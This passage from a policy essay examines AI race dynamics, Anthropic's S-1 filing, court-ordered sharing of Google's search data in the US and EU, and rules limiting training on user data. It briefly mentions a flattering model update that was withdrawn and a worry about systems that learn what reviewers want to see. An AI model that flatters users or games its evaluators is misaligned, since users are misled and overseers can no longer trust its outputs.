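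The October filing seems to take the same position. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. It can therefore give up some profit for safety. But Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that embedded evaluators are the only part of "Pacing the Frontier", a package of measures for controlling the speed of AI development, that Anthropic would accept unilaterally, and that the other measures would have to apply across the industry.

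Memorandum, a newsletter, calls this logic coherent but adds that every participant in every arms race has used it to explain why they couldn't stop. Both points can be true. In a prisoner's dilemma, each firm is right that stopping alone would hurt it badly and change little, but all the firms end up worse off because each acts on that reasoning. Anthropic's products also put pressure on its rivals, which then have the same excuse.

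A sincere firm would offer to stop if everyone else does, but a firm that wanted to race could make the same offer, since it would not have to stop as long as the others refused. Outsiders can learn more from what a firm does to make an agreement possible, such as paying for ways to verify it or supporting laws that would bind the firm itself. Accepting evaluators before rivals do is modest evidence of sincerity.

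The argument against pausing alone is stronger than the argument against restricting alone. A firm that pauses stops improving, so it falls further behind every month. A restricted firm keeps building and selling technical models, and if the earlier estimates are right, it may settle some months behind. That lag could still be too much for a firm whose plan depends on leading, but it doesn't simply leave the lead to the least careful developer. The commercial case rests almost entirely on revenue, which gives a safety-minded firm a reason to sell software to engineers but much less reason to train on what the public likes.

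### Making the leader share its data

Governments can also weaken the flywheel itself, and they have gone furthest in search. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. He said this would "narrow the scale gap" that Google's exclusive deals had created (Fortune, 2025), and he had AI companies in mind as well as small search engines. According to PPC Land, his final judgment covers user data and parts of Google's web index for six years, but not its advertising data.

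The US order has moved slowly. In May 2026, Mehta refused to suspend it during Google's appeal because the sharing was still months away, MLex (2026) reported. The Justice Department must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, so that Google can ask again for a suspension. Both sides have appealed and asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed on 21 October, still listed the argument as unscheduled.

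The European Union has set a firmer date, requiring Google to start sharing search data in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). The Commission issued this binding decision on 16 July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* that Google appealed on 29 September, arguing that the order doesn't make people's searches anonymous enough. Google also asked the court to suspend the order, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026).

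An earlier European scheme shows how such a measure can fail. Google had offered a dataset since March 2024, but only for queries that at least 30 signed-in users had typed identically over 13 months. That rule and a second threshold removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries. PPC Land reports that one company took a licence and acquired only a small sample. In the Cliqz experiment, rare queries were where extra data still helped, so the scheme withheld the most valuable data.

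The new European rules keep more of the rare queries, although Google must still remove those that contain rare terms or are unusually long. The price must reflect the cost of sharing plus a reasonable return, rather than the data's commercial value. Each recipient can have the data for up to five years. The Commission wants recipients to use that time to develop their own search technology instead of copying Google's results.

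Even if it works as intended, the European order won't help a restricted firm. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains that recipients must run a search service with at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. Chatbots that search the web qualify, but a company that only designs molecules does not. Recipients also cannot use the data to train general-purpose AI models. The order should make general firms more equal, which might weaken their incentive to race each other.

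Regulators could in principle make general firms share their chat logs too. That would reduce the advantage of having the most users, but a restricted firm would have safety reasons to refuse the data, and the logs would help more developers train models on human approval. Privacy would also be a bigger problem than in search. The European rules remove unusually long queries, and a useful chatbot conversation is usually much longer than any search.

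Sharing data leaves the revenue loop largely intact, because Google keeps its advertisers and profits at least until better rivals draw users away. Klein and colleagues concluded from the Cliqz experiment that compulsory sharing was necessary for more competition in search but probably not sufficient. The US government apparently agrees, since its cross-appeal asks for Mehta to reconsider a ban on Google's payments to the companies that send it searches. MLex (2026) quotes the government's warning that "a competitive window may close" while Google can use its monopoly profits. A ban would make it harder for Google to use its money to gain users. It would not reduce Google's research budget, and might increase it at first, since Google would save the payments.

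### Limits on learning from users

A law could instead limit how every developer trains on its users' data. It might require users to opt in, exclude some kinds of conversation or ban the practice. A complete ban would end the data loop for the firms it covered, but not the revenue loop. General firms would still earn more than a restricted firm, but they would no longer have the advantage of training on data from their users.

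Such a ban would have a downside for users, because chat logs help developers find and fix faults, as they did at Meta. A lighter rule could let staff read complaints and write tests but keep the conversations and ratings out of training. That would preserve many of the practical benefits of having users.

Enforcement would be difficult because a finished model doesn't show clearly what its developer trained it on. Inspectors would need access to training records, and a firm could still use what it knew about its customers to design synthetic tasks. Foreign developers not covered by the law could go on training as before. The evidence on technical skill suggests they would gain little in chemistry or mathematics. That makes this kind of agreement less fragile than one that requires firms to give up revenue.

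The same idea could replace the safety restriction's ban on assistants. A developer would sell assistants to anyone but never train on its customers' messages, ratings or behaviour. It would keep its subscriptions and business contracts, and so most of the flywheel's value. A firm could probably adopt this rule on its own without falling far behind, except perhaps in coding.

The rule would also give up much of the restriction's purpose. It would stop a model from learning directly which answers win a thumbs-up, removing one cause of the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a model update. But a good general assistant would still need to understand people, and its developer would teach it using internet text and paid annotators. Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about a system that knows what its reviewers want to see would therefore apply almost as strongly.

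A firm could avoid some of this conflict by restricting one model instead of the whole company. It could use income from a general assistant to build a separate technical model, with no human feedback in its training and no access to the assistant's data. Google DeepMind did something close to this with AlphaFold. The technical model would keep its funding and much of its independence from human approval. The assistant would still carry the risks that the restriction was meant to avoid, and the firm would face constant pressure to merge the two models if the assistant became better at science.
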